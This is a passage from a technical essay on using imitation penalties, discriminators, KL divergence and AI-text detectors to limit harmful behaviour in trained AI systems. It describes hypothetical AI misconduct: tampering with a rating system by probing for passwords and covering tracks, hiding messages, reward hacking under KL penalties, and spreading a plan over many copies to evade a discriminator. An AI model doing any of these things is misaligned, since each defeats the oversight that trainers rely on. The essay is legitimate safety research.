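A discriminator can also gain strength by seeing more of the imitator. Dwork, Kim and colleagues worked out in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) how much this helps for programs that predict yes-or-no outcomes. In their example, a medical board audits a program that estimates each patient's chance of surviving five years. The board receives patients' files with outcomes that are either real or randomly generated from the program's estimates, so that a patient with an estimate of 0.7 "survives" with probability 0.7. The program passes if no test available to the board has a distinguishing advantage above ε.

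The board may have any of four levels of access. Its access is the same whether the outcomes are real or simulated, so the access itself doesn't reveal which they are. In the table, s is the size of the board's test, q is the number of questions it may ask, and d is the number of bits in a patient's file. The last column omits constants, including those in the exponents.

| What the board sees besides files and outcomes | Size of program that is enough to pass |
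|---|---|
| Nothing | s/ε² |
| The program's estimate for each patient in the sample | s/ε² |
| Its estimates for any q patients, real or invented | s · q^(1/ε²) |
| Its full code | d^(2^(1/ε²)) |

With s = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, a program of size 100,000 can pass at the first two levels. If the board may ask only ten questions, the bound rises to 10^103.

Part of that jump is unavoidable, because a board that can ask questions can check some of the program's answers against others. Suppose the program must count groups of mutual friends in a social network. Counting groups of five is harder than counting groups of four. But the board can ask, for each person, how many groups of four exist among that person's friends, then add the answers and divide by five. This lets it check the program's count of groups of five without doing the harder counting itself. Similar tests work for groups of six,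 seven and so on. The full proof also handles programs that are wrong on some inputs, by rephrasing each question as several random-looking ones. Under a standard assumption about how hard such counting is, Dwork and colleagues showed that tests that take little computation can force a program to solve problems much harder than the tests could solve on their own.

Access can therefore substitute for computing power, at least where answers to easy questions help with hard ones. Dwork and colleagues concluded that anyone auditing a risk-prediction program, such as those American courts use, should at least be able to query it. But when auditors have such access, no efficient program can pass the audit for some patterns of real outcomes. An imitator facing such a pattern would be unable to match people exactly, like Christiano's block-stacking robot.

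A program can pass the discriminator's test and still be wrong, even when the discriminator can read its code. Suppose half of a hospital's patients need one drug and half need another, and nothing in their files shows who needs which. Doctors examine the patients and prescribe correctly. An AI sees only the files and chooses by coin flip. No test on the files can distinguish its prescriptions from the doctors', yet half its patients get the wrong drug. More computing power would not help the discriminator, but a blood-test result in each file would let it tell the AI from the doctors. Dwork and colleagues note that such richer descriptions may be easy for a person to obtain.

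Language models choose each next token (a word or piece of a word) from many possibilities. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends the approach to such choices, with an efficient method that works however the real data arise. For tests that take a weighted sum of fixed features of the preceding text, with weights and features scaled to size 1, the average gap after N tokens is at most 4/√N, or 0.04 after 10,000 tokens. The guarantee covers only tests chosen in advance. It also concerns predicting each next token in a text that someone else is writing, so it does not carry over directly to pages the model writes on its own.

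### Scoring the human's answer

Taylor's alternative in *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, retrodiction, uses no discriminator. It scores the imitator by the logarithm of the probability the imitator gave to the human's actual answer.

This deals with hidden messages because probabilities add up to 1. An imitator that puts 10% of its probability on doctored answers that no human writes has only 90% left for real ones, so its logarithmic score is on average at least 0.105 per answer (the natural logarithm of 1/0.9) below a perfect imitator's. Nobody has to recognise the doctored answers. The bluffing AI in the first section's table, which a discriminator unable to check facts did not penalise, also scores at least 0.146 below a perfect imitator, without anyone checking a fact.

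Trainers could subtract λ times this shortfall from the task reward. As before, comparing the optimum with exact imitation shows that the shortfall is at most (R_max − R_h)/λ, or 0.04 with the earlier figures. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is then at most √(0.04/2), or about 0.14. At λ = 10, this bound is looser than the 0.04 bound on class distance, and tightening it to 0.04 would require λ = 125. But it applies to every harm, including those that no feasible discriminator could detect. Like the earlier bound, it assumes that the imitator can imitate exactly and that training reaches the optimum.

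The first of the two drawbacks Taylor listed is that people may produce text that is easy to imitate but hard to assign probabilities to. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that states a large number and then its prime factors. A writer can pick two primes, multiply them and write the sentence. But a model that produces the sentence from left to right has to state the number first, and predicting the rest means factoring it, which is believed to be infeasible for large numbers. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) similarly proves that, if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, there is a family of problems where learning to generate examples is easy but learning to predict their labels one at a time is infeasible.

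Taylor suggested letting the imitator produce some hidden working before the text. For the sentence about factors, the working could be the two primes. In training, the system would see the human's whole sentence, propose workings that could have led to it, and use them to estimate the sentence's probability. This is easy here because the sentence ends with the primes. If the human had written only the product, recovering the working would require factoring it. Taylor acknowledged that the method might still be harder than adversarial training.

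Cao and Vempala's main theorem is more encouraging. Suppose a discriminator that reads k tokens at a time can tell a model's continuations from human ones with advantage α. Then lowering the probability of passages the discriminator flags and raising that of the rest reduces the model's average prediction loss by at least α²/(4k) per token. So if no slightly larger model achieves such a reduction, no discriminator within a given size limit has that advantage, and we can know this without building one. The proof covers recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time. It requires very exact training, since with k = 100 and α = 0.04 the reduction to look for is four millionths per token. And although the model's size grows only polynomially with k, the bound on its running time grows exponentially, so the theorem doesn't imply that problems like factoring can be solved quickly.

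Checking whether a larger model does better also helps with the second drawback Taylor identifies, that a raw score does not show how good the imitation is. As Tewari (2025) explains in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, even a perfect model has a positive average loss, equal to the unpredictability of the text. An average loss of 2 could mean perfect imitation of unpredictable people or poor imitation of predictable ones. Training can ignore this unknown floor because it is constant, but a safety case requires knowing how far above it the model's loss is.

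Tewari also describes how errors can compound, as they did for Swamy and colleagues' agents trained only on recorded runs. In training, the model predicts each token from what the human wrote, but when it generates text, it continues from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes.

### Choosing among human answers

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, first proposed a more elaborate scheme for mimicking humans and later simplified it so that the AI only picks one answer from a list that people supply. Because people supply every answer, no discriminator has to confirm that a human could have given the one the AI picks.

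An AI that picks from 1,000 independent answers can still make harm up to 1,000 times as common as it is among people, as can a quantilizer at q = 0.001. But people wrote every option, and the AI's choice can carry at most about 10 bits of hidden information, far less than a page of free text could.

The design would suit a problem where people can produce many candidate solutions but cannot tell which will work, such as choosing among 1,000 proposed experiments. But people still have to write every proposal, and if none is any good, the AI can only choose the least bad one.

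## Whether the penalty can prevent rare harms

Suppose people commit a certain harmful act in one output out of a million, and the AI commits it in one out of ten thousand. If the AI answers a billion questions a day, it will commit the act about 100,000 times daily, compared with about 1,000 times for people answering the same questions.

Even a test that identifies the harmful act perfectly has a distinguishing advantage of only about 0.0001 on a single output (0.0001 − 0.000001). If half the outputs come from each source, a discriminator using it is right 50.005% of the time. Larger samples help a great deal. There is a 63% chance that 10,000 AI outputs include at least one case, and a 95% chance that 30,000 do. The chance for 30,000 human outputs is only about 3%, so a test that labels a batch of that size "machine" whenever it finds a case has an advantage of about 0.92.

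Harmful outputs this rare do occur. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of them drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the highest risks in a set of queries grow predictably with the size of the set, which let them forecast bad behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

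Angell and colleagues also found a way to measure such rates with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations so that it misbehaves often, then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the altered model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and the original is a thousand times less likely to write each of them, the original's rate is one in ten thousand. About 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate of that size. But the method requires the probability of each answer, which is available for a language model but not for a person, so it can measure the AI's rate but not the human rate to compare it with.

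### What the act costs the AI

With λ = 10, an advantage of 0.0001 gives a penalty of 0.001, so the AI gains from the act whenever the act adds more than about 0.001 to expected reward. If the act affects only the rating of its own output, and ratings run from 0 to 1, it can add at most 0.0001, so the penalty deters it. An act with lasting effects can add much more. Suppose the AI answers 10,000 questions a day and uses one output each morning to tamper with the system that records ratings, raising that day's average from 0.6 to 1. The gain is 0.4, which is 400 times the penalty.

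The act may even add nothing to the penalty if, as in the earlier punctuation example, a harmless quirk already sets the class distance at 0.04. Suppose the quirk is that semicolons appear in 30% of the AI's answers and 26% of people's. A test that outputs "machine" when an answer contains either a semicolon or the harmful act would have an advantage of about 0.04007. If T contains that test, the act adds 0.0007 to the penalty at λ = 10, but training has to find an improvement of 0.00007 in the discriminator's advantage.

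A large enough λ overcomes both problems. By the earlier bound, with people earning 0.6 out of a possible 1, holding the excess harm to one in a million requires λ = 0.4/0.000001 = 400,000. But a penalty this heavy would also eliminate almost everything useful that the AI does differently from people. Suppose its answers are slightly clearer than human ones, which adds 0.2 to the average rating and gives the best test an advantage of 0.01. The improvement is worth keeping at λ = 10, where the penalty is 0.1, but not at λ = 400,000, where the penalty is 4,000.

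Trainers also could not measure the distance accurately enough. With a million outputs from each source, chance alone typically moves the measured advantage of an evenly split test by about 0.0007. At this λ, that sampling error shifts the penalty by about 280 points.

Judging outputs in batches allows a much smaller λ. If the discriminator judges batches of 30,000 independent outputs, λ = 10 keeps the class distance between batches below 0.04. The AI's chance of committing the act at least once per batch is then at most about 7%, or about 2.4 per million outputs. But batches also magnify harmless differences. A quirk with an advantage of 0.02 on one output has an advantage of 0.9995 on a batch of 30,000. No advantage can exceed 1, so the harmful act can add almost nothing to the penalty. The AI would have to remove every such quirk before the penalty could discourage the act, and it would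 learn from only one verdict per 30,000 outputs.

### A penalty that needs no discriminator

Trainers can instead penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the AI and a language model trained to predict human text. For an AI policy π and a reference distribution h,

KL(π‖h) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/h(y))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. Both models supply their own probabilities, so no discriminator has to learn the difference. Each output contributes according to its own ratio of probabilities, so a common quirk does not hide a rare harm.

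If the reference model has the human harm rate, and the AI differs from it only in committing the act more often, the divergence is

0.0001 · log(0.0001/0.000001) + 0.9999 · log(0.9999/0.999999) ≈ 0.00036 nats

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. At the same weight of 10, the penalty is 0.0036, nearly four times the penalty from the perfect harm test. The divergence increases slowly as the act becomes rarer among people, and becomes infinite if people never commit it. The distinguishing advantage stays at about 0.0001 throughout.

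The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference probability of each output by e^(R/λ), where R is the reward and λ is the penalty weight, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If rewards are between 0 and 1, no output can become more than e^(1/λ) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. At λ = 10 this factor is about 1.1, so an act with a reference probability of one in a million stays about that rare. At λ = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and the same act could appear in about 2% of outputs.

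This limits the ratio of harm rates, as a quantilizer does, so KL suits rare harms if the reward is bounded and the reference model is right about people. The tampering AI gains 0.4 points on each of 10,000 answers, or 4,000 in all. Even at λ = 10, the limit allows the rate of tampering to rise by a factor of e^400, which is no restriction.

### When the reward contains extreme errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model if the reward has no upper limit and its errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed when the chance of an error above some size falls more slowly than any exponential as the size grows.

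The policy behaves like the reference model nearly all the time but occasionally picks an output with an enormous reward. In the invented example below, the reference model's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, and the policy raises this chance to 10/t.

| Threshold t | Reference model's rate | AI's rate | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | about 15 | 1.06 |
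| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 100,000 | about 15 | 0.00029 |

The gain stays the same while the penalty almost disappears. If the high rewards are errors and the true value of outputs is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference model is no more useful than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the observation that a measure stops being reliable when people aim at it. But if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, optimising under a KL penalty produces useful behaviour.

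The two reward models they examined mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best of these in 1% of its outputs would gain less than 0.03 in average reward while adding about 13 nats of KL divergence. The theorem shows that, when rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies gain a lot of reward with little divergence, but training might not find them, and a bounded reward rules them out. Bounding is a drawback when the stakes really are extreme, since a trading system with capped rewards has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

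A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post that presents the same result, objected that a reward large enough to reshape the policy should be easy to spot as an outlier during training. The post had said it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the reference model by its actions, and the wording then changed to "difficult". The objection is a good one for training as it usually works, since trainers can inspect the reward even when the output looks normal. But inspecting the reward does not help if the AI works out what the reward function favours and first acts on it after training.

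*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends the chi-squared divergence as the penalty instead. This divergence averages the ratio π(y)/h(y), rather than the ratio's logarithm, and then subtracts 1. In the worked example it is 0.0098, about 27 times the KL divergence. If people committed the act once in a billion outputs instead of once in a million, the KL divergence would rise only to 0.00105, but the chi-squared divergence would rise to about 10.

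In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a related family, the Rényi divergences, which also weigh large ratios more heavily. They made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, and trained a small language model on these scores. Under a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's rating of the outputs first rose and then collapsed. Under the Rényi penalties, it rose and levelled off. A second experiment, with meaningless token sequences that exploit a reward model, showed a similar contrast. However, all the penalties had the same weight, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from penalising the model more.

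Other researchers have worked on the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a KL penalty helped a great deal with an ordinary reward model, but that the policy did better without the penalty when the reward model was trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for KL penalties with imperfect models, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

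### When the reference model is wrong about people

Training a model to predict people does little to make its estimates of rare harms accurate. If people commit a harmful act once in a million outputs and the model predicts once in ten thousand, its training loss is only about 0.00009 nats per output higher. When this model is the reference for the penalty, an AI that commits the act once in ten thousand outputs matches it exactly and receives no penalty.

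Cohen and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this problem is worst in new situations. A careful predictor that has never seen a person in some situation can rule out little, so it assigns some probability to things the person would never do. A reward-seeking agent can then exploit that probability.

The proof by Cohen and colleagues uses an idealised predictor that treats every computer program as a possible description of the person and favours short programs. For any program that describes the person well, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some event occurs, then pursues reward. If the event has never happened, no data can distinguish the two programs. If the second program is 20 bits longer, the predictor gives it about a millionth of the first one's weight. An agent that follows the second program after the event receives a one-time penalty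 of about 14 nats, however long it continues. At λ = 10, this subtracts about 140 points, while the tampering AI gains 4,000 a day. More human data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which Cohen and colleagues show happens extremely slowly.

They also proved that a limit on total variation distance, the quantity a perfect discriminator measures, does worse even with a perfect model of people. It lets the AI take an action more often than people do only if that action maximises expected reward, and these are the actions to worry about if the reward is flawed. A limit of 0.0001 would allow the harmful act once in ten thousand outputs even if no person ever committed it, whereas any finite limit on KL divergence from people would forbid it.

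In the experiment, a language model played a teacher talking with a student. Mixtral, a base model, wrote the student's lines and served as the reference for the teacher. The teacher earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive in tone. It had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing too. An empty reply scored as neutral, worth half a point. With 20 nats, the teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. The reference model then predicted more silence, so the later ones used almost none of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. The 10-nat budget was too small for the spacing change, and the teacher kept the conversation silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained base model the better teacher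 in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat version and 85% with the 10-nat version. In longer conversations, empty replies became more frequent with 20 nats and stayed about as frequent with 10, although the same budget had to cover more text.

A budget of 10 nats is roughly enough to make something that happens once in 22,000 conversations certain. Cohen and colleagues doubted that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the teacher in the experiment was further from real people than from the model of people. The experiment shows an agent exploiting a predictor's uncertainty in the way the proof describes, but silence is a mild failure, and it was simple for reasons other than maximising reward, which is the reason the theory gives. Cohen and colleagues also discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because its agent had learned to earn much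 less reward than the others.

The proposed remedy is to measure the AI's divergence from the cautious imitator described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it. If the true description of the person is among those models, the penalty is at least as strict as one that measures divergence from the person. No one has found a practical way to compute this penalty for a language model, and the AI would sometimes have to stop and ask for help.

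### Harms that take many steps

The best defence of the imitation penalty is that severe harms often take many steps. Suppose tampering with the ratings requires 1,000 outputs that no person would write, such as probing for passwords and covering tracks. If the discriminator recognises each of them and no quirk hides them, the AI loses 10 points for each at λ = 10. The total loss of 10,000 points is more than the 4,000 it gains from a day's inflated ratings.

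Each step of the plan may look ordinary on its own. But if each of 35 independent steps is 1.5 times as likely from an AI carrying out the plan as from a person, the whole sequence is over a million times as likely. A discriminator that reads the entire episode can therefore recognise a plan that it would miss in any single action. But if only one episode in ten thousand contains the plan, and the trainers penalise each episode once, the advantage is still about 0.0001. They would instead need to judge each step using the whole episode and penalise every step. A discriminator that reads the steps as they happen during use could also stop the plan before it is complete, whatever the value of λ.

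Laidlaw and colleagues provide some evidence that a penalty should consider more than single actions. They trained a discriminator to compare the situations an AI reaches with those reached under a trusted policy, and used its output to set the penalty. In one task, an AI gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients under a reward that overweighted the cost of insulin. An AI that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the trusted policy in its actions, but its patients' glucose levels left the healthy range. AIs penalised for differences in actions alone did no better than the trusted policy on the true measure of health. Penalising differences in situations and actions together closed most of the gap between the trusted policy and one trained on the true measure. Chi-squared and KL penalties did almost equally well, so most of the benefit came from what the discriminator compared.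 Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty weight for each method using the true measure, which trainers would not normally have.

In a LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, a commenter suggested checking whether behaviour looks normal at several scales, from individual tokens to a summary of the whole conversation. The silent teacher would probably fail this check, because a summary of the lesson would be very strange even though each further silence was easy to predict. The agent in AISI's hacking exercise also left a long trail of research and invented accounts.

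An AI could weaken this defence by spreading a plan over many conversations or copies of itself, unless the discriminator evaluates them together. Some serious harms also take only one output, such as recommending a lethal dose in an otherwise sensible answer about medication.

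## What AI-text detectors show about automatic discriminators

AI-text detectors are automatic discriminators that classify a text as written by a person or a machine. Schools, publishers and academic conferences already use them. A developer could build an imitation penalty from a detector by subtracting reward whenever it flagged an answer as machine-written. The penalty would then discourage whatever features make the detector flag a text.

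### How detectors work

A detector usually gives each text a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text. The ROC curve plots the share of AI text caught against the share of human text flagged at every threshold. The area under this curve, or AUROC, is a common measure of accuracy. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

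The simplest detectors use the probabilities that a language model assigns to the tokens of a text, often summarised as a single number called perplexity. If the model assigns every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Language models mostly generate tokens to which they assign high probability, so their text tends to have lower perplexity than human text. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.91 with perplexity alone, but only after reversing a score that had treated high perplexity as a sign of machine text. DetectGPT, a more elaborate method, makes small changes to a text and checks whether the model then assigns it a lower probability, as usually happens with the model's own writing. In terms of the ideal discriminator D*, these methods estimate p_AI and rely on a rough assumption about p_human.

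Trained classifiers are neural networks that learn from texts labelled "human" or "AI". They resemble the discriminator in a GAN, except that no generator adapts to them. Baidya and colleagues trained five on answers from people and from ChatGPT or Mistral-7B, a small open model. They first matched each human answer with an AI answer within 20% of its length, because AI answers tend to be longer and a classifier could otherwise tell them apart by length alone. On new answers from the same source, all five reached an AUROC of at least 0.994. OpenAI released its own classifier in 2023 and has since withdrawn it (Le Recul, *Détecteurs de texte IA*, 2026).

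### How accurate they are

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human texts it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of AI texts it misses. Subtracting both from 1 gives its distinguishing advantage.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres ranging from novels to restaurant reviews, and on passages of similar length and content from GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Claude models. Pangram, a commercial classifier, flagged less than 1% of the human passages in every genre and missed at most 2% of any model's passages in any genre. GPTZero, also commercial, flagged up to 2.4% of the human passages and missed up to 7% of a model's. An open-source classifier trained on the output of the 2019 model GPT-2 did far worse, flagging 78% of the human news articles and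 86% of GPT-4.1's, an advantage of only 0.08. Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold using the same passages they tested it on, which makes all four look more accurate than they would on new passages.

Several groups have since tested newer versions of Pangram. Epoch AI, a research group, used 495 passages that 99 well-known authors wrote before 2022, and text from three models released in 2026. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) combined 24 public collections of essays, fiction, news and other writing. One of its co-authors works at Pangram. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) checked web pages from a control period and machine text in languages other than English. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) used abstracts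 of scientific papers.

| Evaluation | Kind of AI text | Human texts Pangram flagged | AI texts Pangram missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Written from a short prompt | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| Epoch AI | Written in a particular author's style | 0 of 495 | 30 of 297 |
| Desai and colleagues | Written entirely by AI | 0 of 9,687 | 3% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Not in English | 2 of 20,100 | 29% |
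| *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* | Human abstracts rewritten by AI | 1 of 5,000 | 26.5% to 45.2%, depending on the field |

The false-positive rates are tiny in every test, and the larger samples make this convincing. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) is weaker evidence because its sample is small. It reports that Pangram and GPTZero correctly labelled all 200 human texts, but a detector that flags 1.5% of human texts would still have about a 5% chance of doing so.

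The misses vary much more, partly because papers disagree about what counts as AI text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human abstracts that an AI had lightly edited. It passed the other 20% to 36%, which is not far from the rates in the last row of the table. The paper behind that row treats such passes as misses, while the 2026 paper treats the flags as false accusations against honest authors. Trainers collecting human answers would also have to decide whether AI-edited text counts as human. If they let people polish their answers with an AI, the human reference distribution will include some assistant style.

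Classifiers also lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. All the classifiers that Baidya and colleagues trained did worse on the collection left out of their training, and no detector of any kind stayed accurate across both new models and new subjects. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) investigated why in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*. They trained a separate detector for each combination of seven language models, six styles of prompt and four kinds of text, then tested it on the others. Accuracy was nearly perfect on familiar material and substantially lower elsewhere. The size of the drop often correlated with changes in surface features, such as how often the texts used past tenses or particular pronouns. No single feature explained every case, and the correlations do not prove that the detectors relied on these features.

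General-purpose language models are now an alternative to specialised detectors. They did much worse than trained classifiers in Baidya and colleagues' tests, but the language models tested were small or old. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose in a sample of 860 documents rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. On their full collection, Gemini 4 Carbon caught as much AI text as Pangram and flagged one human text in 9,687. Across 61 models, accuracy closely followed general capability. The relationship was clearer than in the games Mitropolsky and colleagues had models play against each other, perhaps because nobody told the writers of these texts to fool a judge.

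All detectors lose accuracy, sometimes nearly all of it, against text that someone has optimised to pass.

### Base models pass as human

Most of these tests use text from AI assistants. Developers first train a base model only to predict text, nearly all of it written by humans. They then train it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, which makes it an instruction-tuned model. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, measured how much this second stage affects detection by GPTZero and Pangram.

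The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, each continued the first sentence of 256 human-written passages. The detectors scored only the continuations. On average, GPTZero gave the base model's text a 96.7% probability of being human, and Pangram gave it 98.8%. For the instruction-tuned version, the figures were 30.3% and 17.1%. A second small model, Qwen3-8B, showed a similar gap.

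A machine wrote all of these continuations, so a general detector of machine writing should have flagged both versions. Xu and colleagues conclude that the detectors respond mainly to the statistical traces of assistant training, and also to the context in which a passage was generated. They leave open whether better training methods could avoid these traces.

Their reading fits how trained classifiers work. A classifier approximates D* for the AI texts in its training set. If assistants wrote most of those texts, p_AI in the formula is effectively the probability that an assistant would write the passage. The classifier will then score a passage as human if people often write such passages and assistants rarely do, even if an AI wrote it.

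Desai and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When they asked models to explain their verdicts, the explanations cited hedged claims as a sign of AI prose. Claude Opus 5.5 also identified the company behind 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. The explanations associated GPT with aphorisms, Claude with dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini with clichés and strings of adjectives. These are habits of particular assistants, and an AI could lose all of them without becoming any more humanlike in what it is willing to do.

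The experiment does not show that base models write exactly like people. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues trained simple word-based classifiers on text from GPT-2, which had no assistant training. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.73 on single passages and 0.97 on pairs. GPT-2 is a much weaker writer than Llama-3-8B, but the result suggests that a detector trained to catch base models might succeed. Neither experiment measured how harmful the texts were.

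### What a penalty built on a detector would enforce

If trainers used Pangram as the discriminator and had it output "machine" with the probability it assigns to that label, its distinguishing advantage would be 0.817 higher for the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B than for the base model. At λ = 10, the instruction-tuned model would lose about 8.2 more points of reward than the base model, while the task reward ranges only from 0 to 1. No improvement in helpfulness could offset this penalty, so training would push strongly against assistant style.

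The penalty would not discourage dangerous answers in the same way, and might even encourage them. Developers also use assistant training to teach models to decline dangerous requests, so a polite refusal in the usual phrasing is typical assistant text, whereas a dangerous answer in the style of a forum post may look human. How much the penalty would reduce refusals is unknown, but it gives the model no incentive to keep refusing.

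The low false-positive rates that make detectors fair to human writers also make them poor at restraining harm. In the earlier formula, raising the AI's harm rate increases the class distance in proportion to *a*, the discriminator's advantage at telling harmful from harmless human texts. Suppose a detector flags one human text in 10,000, and 1% of human texts are harmful. Even if all its false positives were harmful texts, it would flag only 1% of the harmful ones, so *a* could be at most 0.01. If a harmful answer gets 0.4 more reward than a harmless one, λ would have to exceed 40 for the penalty to outweigh the gain. If the false positives are unrelated to harm, *a* is zero and no λ is large enough.

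Teachers want a detector to classify every human essay as human, even cruel or false ones, but a discriminator meant to prevent harm must rate harmful answers as more likely to be AI-written when the AI gives them more often than people would. The calculation assumes that the AI's harmful answers resemble human ones and that the penalty uses the detector's yes-or-no verdict. The detector's scores might carry more information about harm than the verdict does, and if it were retrained on answers from an AI that does more harm than people do, it could learn to use that information.

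Some detectors respond to features that matter even less than style. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) found that three public detectors treated line breaks within a text as evidence of a human author. A penalty based on these detectors would partly reward the AI for using line breaks.

A discriminator that judges content would be more useful. Desai and colleagues also asked models whether a person or an AI had come up with a text's ideas, meaning its claims, events and organisation. On the 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 was correct about 97% of the time, and 98% of the time when a person had put an AI's ideas into their own words. Other models were less accurate on these reworded texts, and Gemini 4 Argon recognised only 30% of them. But the explanations for these judgements mostly cited explicit morals as a sign of AI ideas and precise technical detail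 as a sign of human ones. A penalty based on these cues would discourage moralising and encourage detail, even in an answer that explained how to do something dangerous.

If the reference is a single well-known writer, a stronger discriminator could also hold the imitator to that writer's habits. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public, using only the text. However, recognizing a writer's habits is different from knowing what they would refuse to do.

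Cost would also affect the choice. According to Desai and colleagues' figures, checking 1,000 documents of about 750 words costs $376 with Pangram and $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model. At those prices, checking a million answers of that length during training would cost about $376,000 with Pangram or $27,000 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

### How detectable a good imitator can be

Present detectors might simply be looking for the wrong things. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to every detector, including the ideal one. The advantage at any threshold cannot exceed the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text. A detector that flags a fraction *x* of human texts can therefore catch at most a fraction *x* + TV of AI texts, and never more than all of them. The area under that line is the highest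 possible AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance is 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is not much better than guessing. A detector that flags at most 1% of human texts could then catch at most 11% of AI texts. Catching 90% at the same false-positive rate would require a distance of at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues expected detection to become harder because better language models would come closer to human text. As evidence, they sorted GPT-2's tokens into five groups and compared the sequences of groups in its output with those in human web text. The estimated distance between the two was smaller for larger versions of the model. This is suggestive, but grouping tokens hides most differences between texts, so the full distance was probably larger and may not have shrunk at the same rate.

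Pangram's results count against their prediction, because the same bound means that a detector's accuracy sets a minimum for the total variation distance between human and AI text. Pangram caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts in Desai and colleagues' collection and flagged none of the human ones, so the distance between those two sources must be about 0.97 or more. Assistants have become far more capable since 2023, but their text is still easy to tell from human writing. Base models may have come closer to human text, as the Llama-3-8B result would suggest, but a detector can also fail because it never learned the differences that remain.

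Chakraborty and colleagues replied that a detector often has more than one text to judge. Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of an AI's texts and 45% of human ones, and nothing else differs. The total variation distance is 0.1, so one text is weak evidence of its source. But a detector that counts the phrase across about 270 independent texts from the same source reaches an AUROC of 0.99. Halving the distance roughly quadruples the number of texts needed, to about 1,080. The detector needs fewer texts if the AI sometimes writes something no person would, and more if the texts depend on one another, for example because they all discuss the same topic.

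Both results are correct, and they answer different questions. Sadasivan and colleagues show that the distance between human and AI text limits what anyone can learn from one text. Chakraborty and colleagues show that any fixed, nonzero distance becomes detectable with enough texts from a source that stays the same. A social media account that runs on one version of a model is a good example of such a source.

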